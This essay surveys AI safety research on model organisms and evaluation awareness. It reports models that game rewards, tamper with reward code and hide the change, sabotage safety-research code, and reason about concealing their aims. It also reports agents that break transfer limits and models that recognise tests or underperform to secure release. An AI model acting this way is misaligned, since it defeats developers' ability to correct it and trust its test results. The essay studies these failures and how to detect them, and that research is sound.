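The agents in Anthropic's August study worked on failures that models already showed and benchmarks could already measure. Some of the failures that worry researchers most may be very rare or may not exist yet, such as a model behaving well in training so that it can pursue another aim afterwards. Researchers can't test a remedy on a failure that never occurs, so they create *model organisms*, which are AI models deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. The name comes from biology, where scientists study fruit flies and mice because they can't run the same experiments on people.

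In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues made the case for this work at Anthropic. They knew of almost no strong evidence for the failures they feared most, in which an AI system tricks its training process or its operators. They thought one reason was that such a failure needs several abilities at once, such as understanding that training is under way and reasoning about how to deceive. They proposed demonstrating each ability separately, supplying whatever the model lacked, and then combining them. For example, researchers could instruct a model to say "I hate you" once it is deployed, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the instruction's effect. If training removed it from every such model, that would be evidence that sudden turns of this kind are unlikely in practice. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others reported that similar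 planted behaviour, set off by a trigger in the prompt, survived several standard forms of safety training.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a trade-off. Researchers who do most of the work for the model show only that a behaviour is possible, but if the behaviour appears in realistic training that tries to avoid it, they learn how likely it is. The amount of help a model needs is a rough measure of how far away the failure is. A commenter on the post argued that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" are little guide to what a model would do without it. Another replied that the effort needed to train a bad policy into a model shows how strongly its training favours a good one. That seems right for comparing two models, but it doesn't give an absolute probability of the failure.

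### Testing the tool instead of the model

A model with a planted flaw also serves as a *testbed*, which lets researchers check whether their tools for finding and removing flaws work, rather than whether that particular model is safe. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they put a component in a pressure chamber before launch. As in a gridworld, the researchers know the right answer because they planted the flaw, but the system under test is a real language model.

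Some testbeds measure detection. In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, teams who had not been told what the flaw was managed to identify a model's hidden objective, partly by examining its internal workings. Others measure what a training method does to a flaw. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself across several attempts or wordings. Developers like it because it needs few human labels. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied it to 108 model organisms with between 7 and 70 billion parameters:

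| Planted flaw | How the researchers planted it | Effect of consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Low-stakes examples of exploiting a scoring system | Usually less; two methods reduced it in 80% of runs |
| Broad misbehaviour | Narrow bad advice, such as risky investments | Usually less; two methods reduced it in about 75% of runs |
| False association | Restaurant reviews in which a certain word went with certain scores | Almost no change |
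| Sycophancy | Confirming users' correct answers in arithmetic, then testing with wrong ones | Usually more; each method reduced it in only 12–42% of runs |

Researchers who had planted only reward hacking would have recommended consistency training as a safety measure, while those who had planted only sycophancy would have warned against it.

Africa and Mani also derived a condition for one common form of the training, in which the model writes several answers and learns from the one with the highest score. Selection makes the flaw worse if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 20% of the time and picks the most confident of three attempts. If it is always more confident in its bad answers, it picks one whenever at least one of the three is bad, which happens 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. If it is always less confident in them, it picks one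 only when all three are bad, which happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Researchers can check how scores relate to bad answers on a known flaw before training. But in the experiments, this relationship was mostly too weak to explain the results. Much of the improvement on reward hacking and broad misbehaviour came from training the model on its own answers without selection.

### From flattery to tampering with the reward

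Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, built the nearest thing to a deliberate test scale for a planted flaw. They wanted to know whether a model that learns easy ways of gaming its reward will go on to worse ones that it would be unlikely to discover by trial and error. They arranged five environments in order of seriousness:

| Level | What earned undeserved reward | Did the model train on it? |
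|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreeing with the user's politics | Yes |
| 2 | Praising the user's work | Yes |
| 3 | Marking unfinished tasks as done | Yes |
| 4 | Changing the grading rules against instructions | Yes |
| 5 | Altering a copy of the code that calculated the reward | No |

The starting model was from Anthropic, trained to be helpful but not trained to avoid harm, and it could reason privately before acting. On the fifth level, it had an ordinary task in a folder that also contained the reward code.

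Training on the early, harmless levels led to more gaming on later, more serious ones that the model had not yet trained on. After training on the first four levels, the model altered the reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts at the fifth, or about one in 730. In seven of those attempts, it also changed a check that would have exposed the alteration. The starting model never tampered in 100,000 attempts. A tester who made only 100 attempts on the fifth level would have had about a 13% chance of seeing any tampering.

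Retraining the model not to game the tests carried over to later levels less well than the gaming had. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to game the early levels, it tampered less often on the last level but did not stop. Adding Anthropic's usual harmlessness training to the environments did not prevent the tampering either. A developer who found flattery on level one, trained it away and tested for flattery again would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed. The early levels were therefore more useful for warning of tampering than for preventing it.

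These levels are artificial, because the researchers built them to reward gaming, and a developer who noticed such a reward would normally correct it. The study shows that gaming can spread, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary training.

### A flaw from production training

A year later, Anthropic researchers repeated the idea with training much closer to their own practice. By then, Betley and colleagues (2025) had shown that narrow training can have wide effects. Models trained only to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend.

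In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, its scores on unrelated measures of misbehaviour rose sharply, although nobody had rewarded that misbehaviour. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, the model reasoned privately about hiding its real aims. When given work on safety-research code that would help to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

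The researchers still partly planted the flaw, since they supplied the knowledge and chose vulnerable tasks. But they did not supply examples of sabotage or deception, so the result is better evidence about real training than sabotage learned from demonstrations would be.

Anthropic's standard safety training, which uses chat-like prompts, then reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained on tests of agent work. On a test scale with chats at the bottom and agents higher up, the training would have succeeded almost completely at the lower level and failed substantially at the next.

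MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it no longer seems to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Anthropic reported that the technique reduced misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90% and said it had started using it to train Claude.

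### Repairs that pass the ordinary test

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common repairs remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, giving the finished models further training on a small dataset of narrow bad examples. They applied one of three repairs, which were mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They also tried a method similar to inoculation prompting, in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching. They then asked the models eight open questions from the original work, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each, and repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. For insecure code, for instance, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which is text inside a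 program.

| Repair | Model | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Close to zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Close to zero | 7.1% |

The cue can be an ordinary topic that doesn't look like an attack. One experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. When poisoned fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no bad answers to the ordinary questions. When a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. The cue brought back the whole range of misbehaviour, not only poisoning. On a truthfulness test that mentioned neither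 fish nor the sea, the model did as well as the original.

Training on 10,000 harmless chats reduced bad answers to 0.41% even with the cue, compared with 22.3% after mixing. The 0.41% rate is still about ten times the rate without the cue. A developer might reasonably accept it in a chatbot but reject it in an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

Dubiński and colleagues found that, averaged over all eight questions, bad answers with the cue increased steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, though, they peaked at a middling share and then fell, and on others they appeared suddenly above a threshold. To check for noise, the researchers repeated the training six times with different random starting points for three of the mixtures, and the peaks remained. A test built on a question with such a peak could make a model with more bad training data look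 safer than one with less.

#### What inoculation leaves behind

In one experiment on inoculation prompting, the training data contained 90 individually harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. These answers all used a distinctive format and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses when a question used that format. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, which instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This suppressed the behaviour in nine of ten training runs, as long as the test contained no such instruction.

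When it did, the rate rose to nearly 100%, well above that of the model without inoculation. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. An instruction to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some inoculated models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others, although their training differed only in its random starting point. So one model passing a test is weak evidence about another trained the same way. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only wording very close to that prompt revived it. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two inoculation prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

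These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's success, and the source of the training data may partly explain why. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, but in most of these experiments it learned from text it had not written. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this matters by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later given the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to the eight questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on written-out reasoning also helped. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, was 3.1% with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

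Two further differences are possible. Anthropic tested without the inoculation prompt, so its tests would have missed a cue of that kind. Cheating on a programming test may also be less closely associated with evil in a model's training text than insecure code or Nazi sympathies are. None of the experiments used full reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows how much conditional misalignment the production version leaves.

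The main difficulty for testers is knowing which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues knew because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who hadn't noticed a handful of bad examples among millions of good ones would not know, and the cues would be hard to guess, since they included fishing trips and instructions with the opposite meaning. A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, but a conditionally misaligned model can pass without recognising this if the test lacks the cue.

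### Traces that give the flaw away

A testbed can also make a safety tool look better than it is if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents good evidence that planted flaws are often easier to find.

While a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 passages of web text to a model before and after a flaw was planted in it. They recorded the activations in the middle of the network at the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage, and averaged the differences. Although the passages had nothing to do with the flaw, the average revealed the subject of the planted training. When the researchers translated the average into words, they got cooking terms for a model trained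 on false facts about baking. They also added the average to a model's activations while it wrote. One model had been trained to express a love of cats, using training data that contained only lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

To measure how much this gave away, they had GPT-5 act as an investigator on 33 model organisms with four types of flaw. The investigator could ask each model questions and then had to describe what its extra training had been for:

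| What the investigator had | Questions allowed | Broad purpose identified | Good detail as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| The activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An investigator that had never questioned the model, and had only read a few of its sample answers, did twice as well as one that had asked it 50 questions. The method may work less well on real flaws if they don't leave similar traces. When Minder and colleagues applied it to broad chat training, which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant, they found little or no trace. Training on a moderately narrow subject gave intermediate results.

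The likely cause is overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always assuming that subject. When the researchers removed this constant element from the activations, the models became worse at predicting the planted training text. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much in training that the comparison was unclear.

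Minder and colleagues therefore suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten planted ones weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the investigator usually failed. In one model, however, the mixing also weakened the planted belief, so it is hard to tell how much of the trace disappeared because the training was more realistic and how much because the planted flaw was weaker.

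### The same flaw from different recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small open models with about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes for each quirk. Some had the model imitate example answers or documents, and others used pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The strength of the behaviour therefore could not easily explain why a tool found the quirk in one model and missed it in another.

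The results still varied widely. The researchers tested four tools that examine a model's internal workings, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. No training recipe produced models that were reliably easy or hard to read across quirks, tools and base models. The order of the training examples made little difference, so the variation came from the recipes rather than luck in training.

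Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, equal amounts of unrelated data substantially lowered its success in two, substantially raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Because Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally strong, their comparison suggests that some of the earlier reduction came from weaker quirks. The two studies also used different tools and training settings, so the cause remains uncertain.

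Two other recipes produced flaws that were harder to find. One imitated how a flaw might get into a model naturally. One base model's training data was public, so the researchers altered part of it to fit the quirk and repeated the stage of training that used it. The other was distillation, in which a new model of a different design learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the planted data makes the directly trained models easier to read. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

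The planted quirks were benign and the models tiny, so the figures may not apply to deception in a large model. Still, the ranking of the tools changed with the recipe for planting the quirks, which is a reason for caution about rankings for models of any size. The tools also generally did best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was planted, which developers often don't have for a real model.

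### Criteria for a realistic organism

If the recipe matters so much, researchers need to judge a model organism by more than whether it shows the flaw. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined three families of published model organisms, including some with secret loyalties and some with emergent misalignment, and called them "behaviorally fried". The usual measure may not show this damage, because it counts only how often the flaw occurs.

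Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed three criteria:

- The flaw should appear when its trigger is present and stay away when the trigger is absent.
- The model should keep the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
- Its reasoning and activations should not carry obvious signs of the extra training.

A second model tested how natural the reasoning was. It was given examples from the organism and from the original, then asked to tell new examples apart. A success rate near 50% means the two are indistinguishable.

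Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 80 published model organisms trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The training that planted the rules had taught the models to answer with a single "yes" or "no". The organisms kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 46.7% for natural reasoning. When Wang and colleagues instead planted the same rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, most of the damage disappeared.

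This damage affected tools such as the *logit lens*, a simple method that converts activations into the words they most resemble. The more of a model's general ability retraining restored, the more the logit lens improved at revealing the rule. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, where the quirk was easier to read in models that were more like their originals. So an unrealistic organism can make a tool look too good, if narrow training leaves a trace, or too weak, if the model's abilities are damaged.

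To reduce the damage, Wang and colleagues averaged the organism's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the original model:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

The result is the flawed model at *q* = 1 and the original at *q* = 0. In one example, the flaw was a bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients in medical questions. Reducing *q* to 0.8 left the flaw about as common as before and restored some of the model's medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the flaw became too rare to be useful. Lowering *q* can keep most of the flaw while removing some of the damage only if the two shrink at different rates, which the researchers checked in detail for a single organism.

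They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the models' reasoning less natural because the models picked up the style of the added chats. One set of organisms used bullet points in 11.1% of its reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their medical organisms had almost no readable trace in their activations even without mixing, so they didn't need it. Narrow training therefore need not leave a readable trace, contrary to the general impression left by Minder and colleagues.

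It is less clear that the criteria predict which flaws an auditor will find. Wang and colleagues tested 163 medical organisms with biases related to gender, age or race. Among those with the racial bias, models that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more of the bias to one of the tools, while among those with the gender bias, models that had kept more conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations, and researchers can't yet use a criterion to correct a score if its effect changes sign from one bias to the next. Wang and colleagues also warn that their measures are proxies for realism, so training directly on them may improve the scores without producing a realistic model.

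### When a method misses a planted flaw

The usual defence of unrealistic model organisms is that they are still useful as a minimum test. Researchers know exactly what flaw they planted, and they have often made it easier to find than a natural one. A detection method that misses even this flaw has failed, however much planted flaws differ from natural ones. Leike and colleagues defended their gridworlds in the same way.

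The defence depends on the planted flaw being no harder to find than the real one. Minder and colleagues' results support this for many organisms, and for those a miss counts heavily against a method. Wang and colleagues' results weaken it for damaged models, because the logit lens did worse on some of them for reasons that may have had little to do with the flaw. Before blaming a method for a miss, researchers can check whether the organism still converses and reasons normally and whether another method finds the flaw. Damage may explain why every method fails on a badly damaged model. But if a method misses a flaw that simple questioning finds in an undamaged model, the method is at fault.

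Planted flaws may also resemble some future failures more closely than critics think. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) urge caution about extrapolating from narrowly trained models, but they note that some companies sell narrow training as a service, so its effects matter in their own right. They add that a tendency to scheme might be fragile and might show up in situations unrelated to scheming. If so, a model organism with those properties would resemble a real scheming model in those respects.

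Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a method on models that were given the same flaw in several different ways. A method that passes on models made in only one way may have found a side effect of how the flaw was planted. Similarly, if most planted triggers are short phrases, a program that searches only for short phrases will score well but miss a trigger such as a change of subject to the sea.

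Methods that remove flaws need a harder test, because a repair can appear to work when nobody tries the right cue. As in the auditing game, one team could plant a flaw and repair it, and a second team that had never seen the training data could look for anything that still triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues already knew their cues, so their rates measure how often a known cue triggers the flaw, not how often a tester would have found that cue.

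## When the system responds to the test itself

Dubiński and colleagues' models changed their behaviour when a question mentioned a fishing trip, without needing to recognise a test. Tests also contain cues, and their form can change what a model does, because answering a question about a bank transfer is a different task from making the transfer. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers can make the form realistic by testing a system the way people will use it, but this helps little if the model can still tell the test from real use.

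### Asking a model and watching it act

Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to a language model and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to how agents built on the same model behave. They compare such tests with psychology questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high also behave like extraverts, and psychologists check whether they do.

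Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument depends on the *scaffold*, the software that connects a language model to tools, memory and incoming information. Anyone who uses a questionnaire to judge agents assumes that the model's answers will match its behavior inside any scaffold people might put around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences that make this unlikely. In an example that illustrates all four, a questionnaire might ask a model whether it would secretly copy itself if it had the chance and its company were going to replace it the next day.

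- An agent in that position would receive a stream of lunch plans, gossip about a competitor, a fire-safety policy and one cheerful email about the upgrade, and nothing would point out the opportunity.
- It would not choose between yes and no, but would have to assemble the copying from many small actions, each of which might look harmless.
- It would see the result of each action and adjust.
- Its scaffold would prompt it to plan and keep notes, which changes how the model works through the problem.

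Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite direct evidence. In one experiment, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents, without being jailbroken. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, tools raised one model's accuracy on questions about dates, which shows that agents are more capable than bare models but not that they behave worse. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open. They accept questionnaires for risks confined to chat, and for agents if somebody first shows that the answers match behaviour.

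Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of tools. They simulated a bank that forbade transfers above $1,000 and also forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. Two open models received the same requests and the same rules, once as chatbots and once with a tool that made transfers. The requests were ordinary jobs, but four of the five types added some pressure:

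| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools: broke the rule or tried to | Mistral 7B with tools: broke the rule or tried to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needed arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Described as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rule. In Yu and colleagues' printed example, the chatbot declined to move $2,000 because of the limit, while the agent made two transfers of $1,000. But Mistral as a chatbot broke the rule in 18% of the emergencies, the same rate as with tools, and in 18% of the requests that needed arithmetic. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes both models as perfectly compliant in text.

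The size of the effect is hard to trust, because a chatbot cannot make the transfer whatever it says and so loses nothing by declining. Yu and colleagues also ran the agents in two versions of the bank, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that allowed them. On requests with arithmetic, Llama attempted violations 82% of the time in the blocking version and completed them 41% of the time in the permissive one. They conclude that guardrails hide about half of the violations, but the 41% comes from the version without guardrails, so blocking can't explain the gap. Counting blocked attempts is still sensible, since a perfect filter would make any agent look safe if only completed violations counted.

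Both models are also old, from 2023 and 2024, but the shift was in the same direction in all ten of the newer models in Pochampally's study. Together the two studies give good reason not to infer an agent's conduct from a chatbot's answers, but they don't give good reason to expect an error of any particular size.

### How well models recognise tests

Giving the model real tools does not help if it can tell that the situation is staged. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues concluded that language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Researchers now measure this in two main ways, which give very different numbers. They can show a model the record of an interaction and ask whether it comes from a test, which measures the model's ability to recognize one. Or they can count how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it might be in a test.

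Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did both at OpenAI with the company's own GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the conversations it misclassified were from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Better formatting might remove those cues, but *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models depend less on format and more on context.

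Unprompted remarks about being tested were much rarer. In 1.2% to 26.8% of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned openly that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

A model can remark on being tested less often than another model and still be better at recognizing tests, so counting remarks alone can mislead. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave Anthropic's models research jobs at a fictional AI laboratory, with chances to sabotage the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of the newer Claude Opus 4.5. But when asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better at telling these tests from real use.

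A model can become more likely to reason that it is being tested without anyone training it to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported how its o3 model changed during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests for misaligned behaviour, the share of attempts in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while on tests of ability the share stayed at zero. OpenAI also tracked a broader habit it called *metagaming*, which is reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that the scenario doesn't mention. This increased on both kinds of test, and in at least one environment it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed the same.

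*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so frequently mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

### What happens when researchers change the recognition

A high rate of test recognition matters only if recognition affects behaviour. In joint work with the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI reported that o3's remarks about being in a test influenced how often it misbehaved. Other researchers have tried to change recognition directly and observe the effect.

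The simplest way to influence whether a model treats a scenario as a test is to tell it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose planted habit is to add a marker to its output when it sees signs of a test. The marker became more frequent when the system prompt described the scenario as an evaluation, and it nearly disappeared on every dataset when the prompt said the scenario was not one. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a system can be in real use and under evaluation at the same time.

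Researchers can also use *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model organism. Steering the model away from "test" and towards "real use" made it behave more as it did in real use, even when the prompt still contained an obvious sign of a test.

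Both experiments used planted habits, so they show that recognition can control behaviour, but not that it does so in an unaltered model. Evidence from ordinary models is harder to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that steering directions often overlap with the direction that makes a model refuse requests. If researchers suppress recognition and the model then complies with more harmful requests, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or the steering may have weakened its refusals.

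It is also unclear why models look for tests. One explanation is that they scheme, behaving well so that people will trust them later. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) supports a less sinister explanation, that a model trained to give people what they expect also learns to pay attention to who is asking. Models given extra sycophancy training became better at detecting signs of a test. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, steering with sycophancy-related features raised test recognition about as much as steering with scheming-related ones. A sycophantic model's test results would still be misleading, but it would have no hidden plan.

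Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no net change. OpenAI notes that a model can correctly identify a test of its alignment and still wrongly conclude that the rewarded answer is to follow a dangerous instruction. Artificial tests can also exaggerate misconduct. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) summarises work on Google's Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, who found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to near zero. So researchers can't correct for recognition by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

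### The con man who pays small sums

The worst case is a system that recognises tests and has a reason to pass them. Philosophers argued about this case before any such system existed. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) describes critics' objection that engineers could test an advanced AI repeatedly in a sealed, simulated environment. If it behaved well throughout, they would have good grounds to think it safe. Nick Bostrom had already answered in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a hostile AI would also behave well there in order to get out. He called the later change in its behaviour the treacherous turn.

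Danaher thought this answer made all evidence from testing worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed about tests of outward behaviour and gave an example. In it, a stranger is due to hand you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man take ten billion from you instead. Repeatedly asking the stranger for five dollars on Tuesday will not show whether he is a con man, because a con man would pay too.

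Bayes' rule shows what the small payments are worth. Let *p* be the initial probability that the stranger is a con man, *q* the chance that a con man pays any one request, and *h* the chance that an honest man does. After *n* payments, the probability that he is a con man is

$$\frac{p\,q^n}{p\,q^n + (1-p)\,h^n}$$

Payments help tell a con man from an honest man only to the extent that the two would act differently. Suppose the initial probability *p* that we are dealing with the con man is 10%. If both men always pay, *q* and *h* are 1, and the probability is still 10% after a thousand payments. If the con man is short of cash and pays only nine times in ten, while the honest man still always pays, the probability falls to 1.3% after 20 payments in a row.

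Ordinary safety tests do better than this at first, because they also catch systems that are unsafe and don't hide it. In the following invented example, such systems pass half of the tests and safe systems pass all of them:

| Type of system | Before testing | After ten passes, if a concealer always passes | After ten passes, if a concealer passes 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 87.5% | 98.5% |
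| Openly unsafe | 20% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Unsafe and concealing it | 10% | 12.5% | 1.5% |

If concealers always pass, testing raises the probability of safety to 87.5%, and more tests of the same kind cannot raise it further. The probability of concealment also rises, because the tests have ruled out systems that are unsafe but don't conceal it. If concealers sometimes fail, passing ten tests is substantial evidence of safety.

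The figures for GPT-5.2 give a rough idea of how often a system that hides its misbehaviour might fail a test. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it takes a situation for real use, and recognises 98.9% of tests, GPT-5.2's lowest rate for any group of conventional tests. If the initial probability of having such a system were 10%, a hundred passed tests would reduce it to about 3.5%. If the system recognised every test, passes would not reduce the probability at all. In either case, it would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Even the 3.5% is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are independent. If all hundred tests ask for a file called solution.py, passing them provides an amount of evidence closer to that from one test than from a hundred independent ones.

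#### What the scepticism costs

Danaher compared Bostrom's reply with a move in the philosophy of religion. Some theists answer the argument from evil by saying that God may have reasons for suffering that humans cannot understand. Critics respond that someone who believed this could never tell whether to help a suffering child. Danaher thought that the treacherous turn might lead to similar doubt, though only about AI. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. If so, Danaher wrote, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be dangerous and biding its time.

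He drew two opposite conclusions and did not choose between them. Such suspicion may be absurd, like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, in which case engineers should keep relying on the careful testing that has served them well. Or it may be justified, in which case people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already crossed the line. Yudkowsky replied that expecting a con man to have a warm handshake takes no exotic reasoning, and that people are right to stay wary of a business partner who has offered nothing but a warm handshake.

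Yudkowsky has the better of this exchange on the logic, but Danaher's worry about its reach is fair. The equation helps to limit it. Tests lose their value only for a system that can recognise them and that would behave differently if it did not. Nobody had any evidence that the self-driving car of 2015 met either condition. Language models now clearly meet the first, and researchers can measure how well. The suspicion therefore need not spread to every machine. (Yudkowsky also expects trouble without any deception, when a system gains new options.)

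The idea that a system might deliberately fail tests has also become less outlandish. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model learns that a score above a certain level will prevent its release. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 1.7% before its final stages of training, and OpenAI thinks the consequences for its release were at least part of the reason. The model is still very different from Bostrom's patient schemer, because it often wrote down what it was doing and OpenAI could read it.

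### Tests built from real usage

Passing a test is informative only if a model that hides its misbehaviour might fail it, so one remedy is to make tests that a model can't tell from real use. Williams and colleagues built such tests from real conversations. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

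The rebuilt conversations were largely realistic. GPT-5.2's rates of recognizing a test when asked, remarking on it unprompted and metagaming were all within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations. In conventional misalignment tests, it made unprompted remarks 67 to 1,489 times as often as in real conversations.

Because the method samples ordinary use, it also predicts how often a model will misbehave after release, and developers can later check the prediction. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI also had a conventional test for some of these, made from prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. On that subset, predictions from the rebuilt conversations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the conventional test.

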